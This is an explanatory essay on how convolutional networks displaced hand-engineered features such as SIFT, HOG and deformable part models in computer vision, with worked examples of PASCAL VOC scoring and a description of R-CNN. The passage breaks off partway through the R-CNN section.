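# How convolutional networks displaced hand-engineered computer vision, 2013 to 2016

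## Computer vision before 2013: features, classifiers and scores

Computer vision is the branch of computer science that extracts information from images, such as which objects a photograph contains, where they are, and whose face it shows. From about 2004 to 2012, researchers built most object recognition systems on hand-designed features, chiefly summaries of edge directions. Between 2013 and 2016 they replaced those features, in one task after another, with the outputs of convolutional neural networks, whose internal settings come from training on large collections of labelled images. These tasks included object detection, face verification, body pose estimation, pedestrian detection and the search for pictures of a given object or place.

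Image classification is the task of deciding whether an image contains a given kind of object, such as a car. Object detection also locates each car, usually by drawing a box around it. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel. All three tasks start from a grid of brightness and colour values. Comparing these grids directly works badly because a small shift of the camera or a change of light alters nearly every value. Recognition systems from around 2010 therefore converted the image into features that stay roughly the same under such changes, then tried to decide what the image showed.

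### Edge directions as features

The most influential of these features was the Scale Invariant Feature Transform, or SIFT. Lowe (2004), in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, developed it to match views of the same object across photographs. The method first finds points that stand out from their surroundings at some level of blur, about 2,000 in a typical image of 500 by 500 pixels. It then gives each point a scale and a main orientation, and describes the small patch around the point relative to them, so that the patch rotates and grows with the object.

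The description starts from the brightness gradient, which measures how fast, and in which direction, brightness changes at a pixel. If $L(x,y)$ is the smoothed image, let

$d_x = L(x+1,y) - L(x-1,y)$ and $d_y = L(x,y+1) - L(x,y-1)$.

The gradient has magnitude $m = \sqrt{d_x^2 + d_y^2}$ and direction $\theta = \tan^{-1}(d_y/d_x)$. If a pixel's horizontal neighbours have brightness 90 and 60, and its vertical neighbours 50 and 10, the differences are $d_x = 30$ and $d_y = 40$, so the magnitude is 50 and the direction is about 53°.

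Each pixel now adds its magnitude to a histogram of directions with eight bins, centred on 0°, 45°, 90° and so on. A direction of 53° lies between two bins, so Lowe's method divides the pixel's magnitude of 50 in proportion to closeness, adding about 41 to the 45° bin and 9 to the 90° bin. Without this sharing, the histogram would jump whenever an edge turned by a degree or two across a boundary between bins. The method divides a 16-by-16 patch into a 4-by-4 grid and makes one histogram for each square, which gives 16 × 8 = 128 numbers. The result tolerates small distortions because an edge can move by up to four positions and still count in the same histogram.

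A lighting change that adds a constant to every pixel doesn't affect a SIFT descriptor, because its 128 numbers are computed from gradients, which are differences between pixels. A change that multiplies every pixel by a constant multiplies all 128 numbers by that constant, and scaling the descriptor to unit length cancels this. Glare can still inflate a few gradients, so Lowe then caps every entry at 0.2 and rescales.

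Lowe chose both the value of 0.2 and the layout by experiment. In his tests, a single histogram discriminated very poorly, accuracy rose up to the 4-by-4 grid with eight directions, and more detail beyond that could make matching worse. SIFT is hand-engineered in the sense that a person tried settings and kept the ones that worked, and no training procedure adjusted the 128 numbers to a task such as telling cats from dogs.

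Histograms of oriented gradients, or HOG, apply the same counting to a whole window of the image instead of scattered points. Dalal and Triggs (2005), in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, tested grids of these histograms on detecting people and found that they clearly outperformed earlier feature sets. According to the University of Maryland's lecture slides *Histogram of Oriented Gradients (HOG)*, the method divides a window of 64 by 128 pixels into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and computes a histogram of nine directions for each cell. It evens out contrast within overlapping blocks of 2 by 2 cells, which have 7 positions across the window and 15 down. The result is 15 × 7 × 4 × 9 = 3,780 numbers that roughly describe where the edges in the window lie and which way they point.

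### From descriptors to a decision

SIFT descriptors are an awkward input for a classifier, partly because their number varies between images. One image may have 2,000 and the next 1,500. The usual remedy borrowed from text analysis, which can describe a document by how often each word occurs, ignoring word order. According to *SIFT Meets CNN* (Zheng, Yang and Tian, 2016), this "bag of words" approach reached image retrieval in 2003 and image classification in 2004.

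Csurka, Dance and colleagues developed the classification version in *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints*. They extracted around 640,000 descriptors from 1,776 photographs of faces, buildings, trees, cars, phones, bikes and books. They grouped samples of these descriptors by k-means, which alternates between assigning each point to its nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. The final centres form the vocabulary. To describe a new image, they replaced each descriptor with its nearest centre (quantisation) and counted how often each centre occurred. With 1,000 centres, every image becomes a list of 1,000 counts, however many descriptors it started with. Going from 1,000 centres to 2,500 reduced errors only slightly. The centres, or visual "words", need not correspond to nameable parts such as an eye or a wheel.

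Counting visual words discards their positions, so a face with its parts shuffled would get nearly the same description as an intact one. Later systems recovered some of the layout with spatial pyramids, which divide the image into tiles and count the words in each. Some replaced the counts with richer summaries such as Fisher vectors and VLAD.

A support vector machine, or SVM, then turns the list into a decision. Treat every training image as a point in a space with one dimension per visual word, and label it +1 if it contains a car and −1 if it does not. The SVM is the flat boundary that separates the two groups with the widest margin, where the margin is the distance from the boundary to the closest training point. For a new image $x$ the verdict is

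$f(x) = \text{sign}(w \cdot x + b)$,

where $w$ and $b$ fix the boundary's direction and position. Real data seldom separate so neatly. A penalty therefore lets some points fall on the wrong side at a price, and a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two images, gives the effect of working in a space with many more dimensions, where a flat boundary may suffice. For several categories Csurka and colleagues trained one SVM per category against all the others and took the largest output.

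Labelled examples thus determined the classifier's decision boundary and very little else. K-means fits the visual vocabulary to data without using the labels, although Csurka and colleagues used classification accuracy to choose among several vocabularies.

The standard approach to detection was to slide a window over the image at many positions and sizes, compute features in each window and use a classifier to decide whether it contained the object. Several overlapping windows usually detected the same object, so a final step called non-maximum suppression kept the highest-scoring window and discarded its close neighbours. HOG with a linear SVM worked this way, as did the deformable part models that extended it with movable parts.

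By 2012, vision systems used more components within the same overall design. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) describe a University of Amsterdam detector that represented each candidate region with about 360,000 numbers, using three varieties of SIFT, a 4,000-word vocabulary for each and a four-level spatial pyramid.

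### Convolutional networks

HOG computes its gradients by sliding a small filter, with the three weights −1, 0 and 1, along the rows and columns of the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds the results. This operation is a convolution. A convolutional neural network, or CNN, also begins with convolutions, but it learns the weights during training, for dozens or hundreds of filters in every layer.

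Applying the filter −1, 0, 1 to a row of pixels with brightness 10, 10, 10, 80, 80, 80 gives 0, 70, 70, 0. The filter responds where dark turns to light. Rectification then replaces every negative output with zero, written $\max(x, 0)$. An edge from light to dark would produce −70, which becomes zero, so another filter has to detect it. Without rectification, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation, and extra layers would add nothing.

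Pooling then keeps one number for each neighbourhood, often the largest. For the four outputs above, that number is 70, and it would still be 70 if the edge were one pixel further left. SIFT's histograms give it much the same tolerance to small shifts. The next convolutional layer runs its filters over the pooled outputs, so it can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers can respond to combinations of those. The final layers are fully connected, which means that each output is a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs. The last of them produces one score per class.

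Training starts from random weights. For a batch of labelled images one computes an error $E$, which is large when the network gives the correct classes low scores. Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus from the last layer back to the first and yields, for every weight $w$, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. Each weight then takes a small step downhill,

$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \partial E / \partial w$,

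with the learning rate $\eta$ controlling the size of the step. Repeated over many batches, this adjusts the first filters and the final classifier together and for the same purpose. In the bag-of-words pipeline an error at the classifier had no route back to the definition of SIFT.

Convolutional networks were not new in 2012. Girshick and colleagues trace the design to Fukushima's "neocognitron", a layered, biologically inspired model that lacked a supervised training method, and to LeCun and colleagues, who showed that backpropagation could train such networks. Researchers used them heavily in the 1990s, then largely dropped them as support vector machines became popular.

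Interest in CNNs returned with AlexNet, the network that Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues entered in the 2012 ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. Girshick and colleagues attribute its success to training a large CNN on 1.2 million labelled images and to a few changes to LeCun's design, including rectification and "dropout", which switches off random units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Their own version passes a 227 by 227 pixel image through five convolutional layers and two fully connected layers to produce 4,096 numbers, from which a final layer computes the class scores. After training, the filters in its first layer detect oriented edges and contrasts between opposing colours. Training had therefore produced something close to the first step of SIFT, so any advantage the network had must have come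 mostly from its later layers.

The contest counted a label as wrong when the correct class was not among a system's five best guesses. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the images by this measure, while every other team from 2010 to 2012 mislabelled at least 25%. The number of years of ordinary progress this gap represents depends on the scale used for errors. According to Girshick and colleagues, researchers at the 2012 workshop argued vigorously over how far the result would carry over from naming objects to finding them.

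### Reusing a trained network

One obstacle was a lack of training data. In 2012 the main detection benchmark had 11,540 images for training and validation, about a hundredth of the number used to train AlexNet. A network with many millions of weights can memorise a set that small.

Pre-training gets around this by first training the network on a large dataset, usually ImageNet, whose labels may have little to do with the final task. Fine-tuning then continues the training on the smaller dataset of interest. Girshick and colleagues replaced the layer that scored the 1,000 ImageNet classes with a randomly initialized layer of 21 outputs, one for each of twenty object classes and one for "background". They resumed training at a tenth of the original learning rate so that the new examples would adjust the existing filters without overwriting them.

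One can also skip fine-tuning and use off-the-shelf features, which are the outputs of a pre-trained network with its weights unchanged. These are passed to an SVM or a simple distance measure, just as a list of word counts would be. Results with off-the-shelf features are clearer evidence that filters learned on ImageNet are useful for other tasks, because the filters have not been adapted to the new task. A fine-tuned network usually scores higher, but some of its performance is due to the new data.

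### PASCAL VOC and how it scores a detector

That detection benchmark was the PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge, or PASCAL VOC, which a group of mostly European researchers ran every year from 2005 to 2012. From 2007 it covered twenty classes: people, six animals, seven kinds of vehicle and six household objects. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues explain in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* that they took the 2007 photographs from Flickr because no vision researcher had composed or selected them. Objects in earlier collections tended to be large, well lit and centered, while a motorcycle in a Flickr photograph might be just one item in a street scene.

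A detector submits boxes, each with a class and a confidence. To decide whether a box is right, the organisers use intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box $B_p$ and the true box $B_{gt}$ share, divided by the area they cover together:

$\text{IoU} = \dfrac{\text{area}(B_p \cap B_{gt})}{\text{area}(B_p \cup B_{gt})}$

A detection counts as correct if its IoU exceeds 0.5. This standard is lenient, since a box of exactly the right size can be shifted sideways by almost a third of its width and still pass. Everingham and colleagues deliberately set the threshold low because the ground-truth boxes are themselves uncertain. For example, where to draw the box around a person with outstretched arms is partly subjective.

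Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. Accepting less confident boxes tends to raise recall and lower precision, so a single pair of values is a poor measure of a detector. Average precision (AP) summarises the whole trade-off. Suppose the test images contain four cars, A to D, and a detector returns five boxes, ranked here by confidence.

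| Confidence | Best overlap | Verdict | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | car A, IoU 0.82 | correct | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | car B, IoU 0.70 | correct | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.75 | car A, IoU 0.65 | false (duplicate) | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | car C, IoU 0.55 | correct | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.40 | car D, IoU 0.45 | false (poor fit) | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

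The 0.75 box fits car A well enough, but a second detection of the same object counts as an error. For each level of recall, AP uses the highest precision at that level or beyond. This is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, 0.75 from there to a recall of 0.75, and zero for the rest, because the detector never finds car D. AP is the area under this stepped curve, 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. Until 2009 the organisers averaged the precision at eleven recall levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which here gives 7.5/11 = 0.68; from 2010 they used every point on the curve. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the classes, and papers usually give it as a percentage.

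The score is sensitive to how well boxes fit. Had the last box overlapped car D by 0.51 instead of 0.45, AP would have risen from 0.69 to 0.90, even though the detector's boxes overlapped the same four cars in both cases.

Segmentation uses the same ratio on pixels. The score for each class is the number of correctly labelled pixels divided by the sum of correctly labelled pixels, false alarms and misses. The mean IU is the average of these scores over classes. The 2007 contest had used the percentage of each class's pixels that a system labelled correctly, so a system could score 100% for cars by labelling every pixel "car".

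Shared images and formulas are not enough to make progress measurable. In 2005 the organisers released the test labels, and some participants tried many settings on the test set and reported the best result. Such scores partly reflect how many settings a participant tried. The organisers then withheld the labels until each contest was over. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a retrospective by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues on the years 2008 to 2012, describes the later arrangement, in which the test labels stayed private, participants sent their predictions to an evaluation server, and each method could have only one entry. From 2009 the organisers also kept the old test images and added new ones each year, so they could score every method from 2009 to 2012 on the same 2009 photographs and rule out an easier test as the reason for higher scores.

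A higher score can also come from more training data. The VOC retrospective notes that methods from different years may have trained on different numbers of images. VOC also ran two versions of each main contest, one limited to the training images it supplied and one open to any data except the test set. The open version of the detection contest attracted no entries in 2007 or 2012, so the winning detector of 2012 had trained only on VOC images. That detector classified candidate boxes with a bag of visual words, a spatial pyramid and an SVM. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet belong in the open version. When they began to appear on the server, they differed from the older systems both in their features and in having trained on more than a million additional labelled photographs.

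## Three accounts of the change

Krizhevsky presented AlexNet at the 2012 European Conference on Computer Vision in Florence. ImageNet scheduled the session for 12 October as part of the PASCAL VOC workshop (ImageNet, 2012), so a comparison with VOC's own detection task was hard to avoid. The organisers' slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, list half an hour of discussion after his talk (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012).

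Jitendra Malik, who later co-wrote the detection paper of Girshick and colleagues, was in the room. Writing in Communications of the ACM in 2017, he recalled that the result impressed everyone, but that people doubted whether it would extend to detection and whether other groups could replicate it or it was fragile. There was also no guarantee that training would find a good solution, because gradient descent can only find a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves. Malik had been a sceptic himself, and remembers telling Geoffrey Hinton, Krizhevsky's supervisor, that vision researchers would want results on the real-world datasets they used.

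Yann LeCun, who had developed convolutional networks in the late 1980s, remembers that most of the audience didn't know what one was. He told Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the field's history, that Krizhevsky never explained the idea and that it was "a UFO" to most of the room. An anonymous vision researcher whom Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) interviewed for *Neurons Spike Back* describes an argument. In his account, senior figures protested that the method wouldn't work for recognising objects, and LeCun replied that these were exactly the models he had invented in the 1980s. The researcher's error rates don't match the official ones, so his dialogue may be inexact too.

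The workshop did have some evidence about finding objects. In the contest's localisation task, a system had to name an object and draw a box around it, with five guesses per image. ImageNet (2012) lists an error of 34.2% for the Toronto network trained only on the supplied images, and 50.0% for an Oxford entry that used deformable part models. A wrong name counted as an error however well the box fitted, so some of that gap came from better classification. Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues also point out in *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014) that ImageNet photographs mostly show centred objects and have less clutter than those in VOC.

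The result did carry over. Within about a year, Girshick and colleagues built R-CNN, a detector that used a convolutional network and scored far above its predecessors on VOC. That settled the workshop's question but left open how and why the change happened. There are three accounts: sudden replacement, continuous progress and favourable conditions.

### Sudden replacement

On this account, hand-designed features had stopped improving, and learned features surpassed them almost as soon as researchers tried them seriously. LeCun had predicted something similar. According to KDnuggets' *Talking Machine* (2015), he told a 2011 workshop at MIT that everyone there would be learning their features within five years, and later joked that he had been wrong because it took only three.

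The case starts from a plateau in performance. Girshick and colleagues describe progress on VOC detection between 2010 and 2012 as slow, with small gains from combining several systems or slightly varying methods that already worked. Progress on ImageNet looked similar, with the lowest error rate falling from 28% in 2010 to 26% in 2011. Both winning systems used support vector machines.

The next premise is that the features caused the plateau. Girshick and colleagues open their paper with the words "Features matter" and support the claim with an analogy from neuroscience. SIFT and HOG roughly resemble the complex cells of V1, the first area of the visual cortex, but the brain recognises objects several stages later. Features computed in several stages might therefore be more informative for a classifier. The analogy motivates a deep hierarchy but does not explain why it should be trained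 on labelled photographs.

The account also depends on learned features being general, since otherwise each task would have required its own breakthrough. Razavian and colleagues tested this with OverFeat, a publicly released network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They used 4,096 of its outputs as off-the-shelf features for a linear SVM, on tasks increasingly different from its original one. They concluded that such features "should be the primary candidate in most visual recognition tasks", and that anyone with a new recognition algorithm must compare it with these features.

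Razavian and colleagues' results are a little less clear-cut than their conclusion. On photographs of 67 kinds of indoor scene, the plain network features reached 58.4% accuracy, while the best engineered system reached 64.0%. On 200 species of birds, the network features reached 53.3% and the best engineered system 56.8%. The network features scored higher only after the researchers added cropped and rotated copies of the training images and rescaled the features, which raised the scores to 69.0% and 61.8%. The researchers took the engineered systems' scores from earlier papers, so the comparison doesn't show how much the same treatment would have helped those systems. On the other hand, the engineered bird system had learned from labels for the birds' parts, which the network features didn't use.

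Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by a founder of reinforcement learning, put the change into a much longer history. His argument has four steps:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher.
3. In the long run it reaches a plateau and even holds back further progress.
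4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton attributes the change to the falling price of computation. During a single research project, the available computing power seems roughly fixed, so adding human knowledge seems like the way to improve a method. Over a slightly longer period, computing power grows greatly, and a method that can use the extra computation does better. Sutton gives chess, Go and speech recognition as examples, and writes that vision followed a similar pattern. Researchers once searched for edges or SIFT features, he writes, "but today all this is discarded", and modern networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance.

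Sutton's claim is about which approach wins in the end, and doesn't cover how quickly the change happens. He says that the parallel shift in language processing happened gradually, over decades. His description of vision also fits 2019 better than 2013, when R-CNN still relied on region proposals and support vector machines. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to Sutton's more general claim in *A Better Lesson*, replying that every successful solution so far had needed substantial human ingenuity, and that one should count everything a solution requires, including ingenuity elsewhere. Convolution is a fair example, because LeCun built it into the network by hand, knowing that an object looks the same wherever it appears in an image.

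### Continuous progress

On the alternative account, learned features arrived in many steps, often as parts of systems that people had designed, and the jumps look large only because the earlier record was short or flat. This view has no manifesto like Sutton's. Most of the evidence for it comes from people who were making other points, several of whom would call the change sudden.

Malik writes in Communications of the ACM that the main design features of convolutional networks have stayed the same since the 1980s. At Bell Labs, LeCun trained a network on roughly 5,000 handwritten postal digits and within two months beat others' results on the same data. Cheque-reading products followed in the mid-1990s. Girshick and colleagues note that researchers had been sliding small convolutional networks across images for at least two decades, usually to find faces or pedestrians.

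LeCun also told Mitchell that, the year before the Florence workshop, his group submitted a paper to CVPR, one of the main vision conferences, on a convolutional network that labelled every pixel of an image. He said that the network matched the state of the art and ran fifty times faster than the next best system, but that all three reviewers were scathing. One asked why anyone would learn features that they could hardwire. If his memory is accurate, a network was already competitive on a mainstream vision task before AlexNet, and the change in 2012 seemed sudden partly because vision researchers had not been ready to believe such results. LeCun is not a neutral witness to the rejection of his own paper, although ICML, a leading machine learning conference, did accept it.

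Hybrid systems also make the change look gradual. R-CNN generates about 2,000 candidate regions, computes network features for each, scores them with linear SVMs and removes overlapping boxes. Only the network features were new. Malik credits the result partly to "computer vision ideas such as region proposals". The best bird classifier in the comparison by Razavian and colleagues was also a hybrid. It used engineered part detectors to align each bird's pose before computing network features, and it reached 65.0%, three points more than their network features without the part detectors.

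Then there is the arithmetic of trends. To express a jump as years of earlier progress, one computes

$\text{years} = \dfrac{\text{size of the jump}}{\text{earlier gain per year}}$.

According to rounded figures from Deng and colleagues, the best ImageNet error fell from 28% to 26% in 2011 and then to 16% in 2012. The 10-point drop in 2012 equals 5 years of progress at the earlier rate of 2 points a year. Had the 2011 winner scored 27%, the drop would have been 11 points, or 11 years of progress at 1 point a year. A one-point difference in a single contest therefore more than doubles the apparent break. If a benchmark had been flat beforehand, any improvement would count as infinitely many years of progress.

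Small steps are also likely when many groups compete on one benchmark, because one group usually publishes part of a gain before any group can achieve all of it.

The weak point of this account is that using familiar parts doesn't guarantee that scores will rise gradually. Girshick and colleagues used the same region proposals as the University of Amsterdam's detector so that they could make a controlled comparison with earlier work. Changing one stage of a pipeline can produce a large gain even if the other stages stay the same. Similarly, a decade of cheque reading shows that the method was old, but not that results on photographs had been improving steadily.

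### Favourable conditions

The third account holds that, because convolutional networks had existed since the 1980s, something else must explain why they took over in 2012. Its holders include people at the centre of the events. Malik credits "big data" and "big computation", alongside technical innovations such as rectification. Hinton, in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, says that networks suddenly took off again once they had better hardware, more data and slightly better techniques. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, says that neural networks, a large dataset and graphics processors converged in AlexNet.

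Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* gives the numbers behind this. A network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 trainable weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. Training a thousand times as many weights requires far more examples, and Caltech 101, a standard dataset from Li's doctoral work, had only 9,000 images. When Li and her student Jia Deng planned ImageNet, they calculated that student labellers would need more than 18 years to label the images. Using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, cut the time to two years. Krizhevsky and his colleague Ilya Sutskever trained AlexNet on two Nvidia graphics cards, which ran hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor.

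Shared software made the method available to other researchers. Razavian and colleagues imagine a researcher who hears about deep learning over coffee and regrets having "neither the time, GPU programming skills nor large amount of labelled data" to try it. The release of OverFeat removed most of these obstacles because its makers had already trained the network. Girshick and colleagues likewise trained their network with Caffe, an open-source library. In *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, Li and Krishna (2022) argue that much of the progress also came from researchers converging on critical problems, a pursuit that had led to ImageNet as well.

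If conditions explained the networks' success, networks should have had little or no lead where those conditions were missing. For instance, ImageNet's labels teach a network to treat all buildings alike, which prepares it poorly to find other photographs of one particular building. Razavian and colleagues' retrieval experiments partly fit this account. The researchers left out rival systems that check the 3D geometry of a match, because they expected to lose to them. Against the remaining systems with compact descriptors, their network features won on every benchmark except one of sculptures. That is still more wins than one would expect on a strict version of this account.

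It is hard to explain the change by data alone, because the other teams in the ImageNet contest had the same training images. The support vector machines that won in 2010 and 2011 also had over a million labelled photographs, and their results barely improved from one year to the next. More data and faster chips can explain why the change came in 2012 rather than 1998, but the features or the architecture must explain why networks gained much more from them than the older systems did.

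### Where the accounts conflict

Much of what the three accounts claim can be true at once. Conditions may build up slowly and still produce a sudden jump when the last of them arrives, which is roughly what Hinton describes. A detector's score can rise sharply while most of its stages stay the same. Sutton's essay fits the favourable conditions account about as well as it fits sudden replacement, because he treats cheap computation as the ultimate cause.

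The sudden-replacement and continuous-progress accounts differ most sharply on whether scores broke with their earlier trend. Object detection is the best test, because PASCAL VOC had several years of comparable results before the first networks appeared on its server. The years after R-CNN also matter, because they show whether one large gain was followed by small ones or by more large gains, each from a separate idea.

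If there was a break, it could have come from the learned features, the additional labelled images or the design of the network. R-CNN changed all three at once. Separating their effects requires experiments that vary some while holding others fixed, or comparisons on a task such as face verification, where research groups trained on image collections of very different sizes.

Sutton says that vision researchers discarded the old ideas. If the continuous account is right, many of those ideas should have survived in the new systems. Semantic segmentation and human pose estimation are good test cases because engineers had built explicit models of structure for both, describing which labels neighbouring pixels tend to share or how an elbow can sit relative to a shoulder. Networks might have made these models unnecessary, or just given them better inputs.

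Learned features took longer to displace engineered ones in pedestrian detection and image retrieval. If general learned features were simply better, this delay needs explaining. The available training data or networks may not have suited those tasks, and the engineered systems may also still have had room to improve.

Finally, how quickly researchers switched is a separate question from how quickly scores rose. LeCun claims that in 2012 CVPR wouldn't accept a paper that used neural networks, and that by 2014 it wouldn't accept one that didn't. He is surely exaggerating, but other recollections also describe a quick reversal. Large gains could have persuaded people. Hybrid systems could have let them keep most of their expertise, and public code could have made neural networks easy to try. LeCun himself told Mitchell that a lot of it is social. Benchmark scores aren't enough to decide between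 these explanations, which depend on what researchers knew, how hard it was for them to switch, and what their colleagues were doing.

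## Did object detection break with its trend? R-CNN on PASCAL VOC

Before R-CNN, progress in object detection came mostly from one family of detectors, the deformable part models (DPMs). Everingham and colleagues describe the DPM as the reference method for the VOC contests from 2008 to 2012. Teams led by its main developer, Pedro Felzenszwalb, were joint winners in 2008 and 2009, and many later entries extended the code they released.

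### How a deformable part model works

A single HOG template is rigid. It works for a bicycle seen from the side, whose wheels and frame are always in about the same places, but when a person lifts an arm, its edges move out of the cells where the template has weights for them. A DPM allows for this movement by combining a coarse root filter, which covers the whole object, with a few part filters, often eight, which cover smaller areas at higher resolution and can shift relative to the root. Each filter is a grid of weights on HOG features, and its response at a position is the weighted sum of the features there.

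Every part has an anchor, which is its usual position relative to the root, and a deformation cost, which grows as the part moves away from the anchor. With the root at position $s$, the score is

$\text{score}(s) = F_0 \cdot \phi(s) + \sum_{i} \max_{q} \left[ F_i \cdot \phi(q) - d_i(q - s - v_i) \right] + c$

$\phi(s)$ is the HOG features under a filter placed at $s$, $F_0$ is the root filter, $F_i$ is the filter for part $i$, $v_i$ is that part's anchor and $c$ is a constant. The penalty in each direction is the quadratic $d(r) = ar^2 + br$ with $a > 0$.

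Suppose the root filter for bicycles gives 1.2 at some position. The front-wheel filter gives 0.3 at its anchor but 0.9 two cells to the right. If the penalty for moving $r$ cells is $0.1r^2$, moving two cells subtracts 0.4 and leaves 0.5, which is more than the 0.3 at the anchor. A response of 1.1 three cells away would leave only 0.2, because the penalty there is 0.9. If the rear-wheel filter gives 0.6 at its anchor and the constant is −1.5, the total is 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 0.8.

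A detector has to find these maxima for every root position at every scale, commonly about 250,000 positions per image for HOG. The distance transform makes this practical by sharing work between neighbouring positions. Most classes also need several models, called components, because a car looks different from the front than from the side. The detector takes the highest-scoring component.

VOC's annotators drew a box around each bicycle but did not mark its wheels, so the part positions are hidden during training. Write all the filters and deformation costs as one long list of weights $w$, and let $z$ stand for a choice of component and part positions. A window $x$ then scores $f(x) = \max_z w \cdot \Phi(x, z)$, where $\Phi$ collects the matching features and displacements. Training minimises the usual SVM objective,

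$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C \sum_i \max(0,\ 1 - y_i f(x_i))$,

where $y_i$ is +1 for windows that contain the object and −1 for the others. The procedure alternates between two steps. It uses the current weights to find the best part positions in each bicycle, then holds those positions fixed and retrains the weights. Windows without a bicycle don't need fixed positions, since every arrangement of parts in them should score low. Researchers call this a latent SVM, and lecture slides from the University of Washington list it among the DPM's three main ingredients, beside HOG features and efficient part matching.

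Besides the final yes-or-no decision, a DPM learned from examples what a part such as a wheel looks like in HOG features and how far it may move from its expected position. Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014), in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that the whole detector can be written as a small convolutional network. Max pooling, for instance, is the same operation as placing a part with a penalty of zero inside a fixed window and infinity outside it. HOG itself, however, was not learned and stayed as Dalal and Triggs had designed it.

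### Was there a plateau?

The table gives the best score in each year's contest. The scores come from University of Pittsburgh lecture slides, which cite the VOC results pages. The counts of training images come from the retrospective by Everingham and colleagues, which starts in 2008. "Multiple kernels" means a learned weighting of several similarity measures, each computed from different features.

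| Contest | Best mAP | Training images | Main ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 17% | – | DPM |
| 2008 | 23% | 4,332 | DPM; HOG with bag of words |
| 2009 | 28% | 7,054 | DPM; multiple kernels |
| 2010 | 37% | 10,103 | extended DPM |
| 2011 | 41% | 11,540 | extended DPM, multiple kernels, selective search |
| 2012 | 41% | 11,540 | selective search, extended DPM, multiple kernels |

The best score rose by 24 points in four years and then didn't rise the next year. One flat year is weak evidence on its own that a whole approach has reached its limit. The yearly scores also aren't strictly comparable, because each contest had its own test images and the organisers changed the formula for average precision between 2009 and 2010, when the largest gain occurred. When Everingham and colleagues compared the methods of 2009 to 2012 on the 2009 images alone, the best score rose gradually for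 most classes, although the trend was weaker than in classification.

Another possible explanation for the flat year is a lack of new training images. The organisers added about 3,000 in 2010 and 1,400 in 2011, but none in 2012, when detection scores stalled. In the segmentation contest, they added over 30% more labelled images in 2012, and accuracy kept rising. With so few years to compare, this could easily be a coincidence. But if too few training images held detection back, the plateau is weaker evidence of the limits of SIFT and HOG than Girshick and colleagues took it to be.

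Better evidence comes from engineered systems that appeared after the last contest. On the VOC 2010 images, the best contest entry had scored 37%. By 2013, SegDPM, which added segmentation cues to a part model, had reached 40.4%, a gain of about three points in three years. On the VOC 2011 images, *FLAIR*, a method from a 2014 conference, reached 40.6% without outside training data, according to the score collection *Detection datasets results*. The 2011 contest winner had already scored about the same, 41%.

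Results on the VOC 2007 images were different. The same collection lists 29.0% for the DPM as published in 2010, and Girshick and colleagues give 33.7% for its latest public release. *R-CNN for Object Detection* (Mercan, 2014) lists 41.7% for Regionlets, a 2013 detector that also used hand-designed features. This was eight points above the latest DPM, just before R-CNN appeared. The benchmarks may differ partly because the VOC 2007 test labels are public, so researchers can tune their systems on them. They also differ because the contest winners were often large combinations of detectors and scene classifiers, while the VOC 2007 figures are for single detectors, which had more room to improve.

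Combining systems would not have helped much. Picking the best of the eight 2012 entries for each class gives an average published score of only 42.8%. I would call progress slow but not quite halted, with the strongest systems gaining somewhere between zero and a few points a year.

### How R-CNN works

A 2012 entry from Oxford used a DPM to propose 100 candidate boxes per image, then rescored them with richer features. Its team included Ross Girshick, who later led the work on R-CNN. R-CNN also proposes boxes before classifying them, but it gets them from selective search, the method used by the University of Amsterdam's winning 2012 entry.

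Selective search first divides the image into many small segments of similar colour. It then repeatedly merges the two most similar neighbouring segments until one segment covers the whole image. The box around every segment formed along the way becomes a candidate, so the candidates vary widely in size. The method uses no information about object classes. On VOC images, its roughly 2,000 boxes include a good match, with an IoU of at least 0.5, for about 98% of the objects. Running a large network at the hundreds of thousands of positions that a DPM evaluates would have been very slow, and selective search cuts that number by about a factor of a hundred.

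AlexNet's fully connected layers need an input of fixed size, so R-CNN stretches or squeezes each box to 227 by 227 pixels, which makes a tall, narrow bottle look fat. Girshick and colleagues also tried keeping the proportions, but distorting the box and including a 16-pixel border of its surroundings beat the alternatives by 3 to 5 points of mAP. The network turns each distorted crop into 4,096 numbers.

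One linear SVM per class then scores these numbers. For 20 classes, this means multiplying a 2,000 × 4,096 table of features by a 4,096 × 20 table of weights, which takes almost no time. Finding the proposals and computing the features takes much longer: 13 seconds per image on a graphics card and 53 seconds on an ordinary processor.

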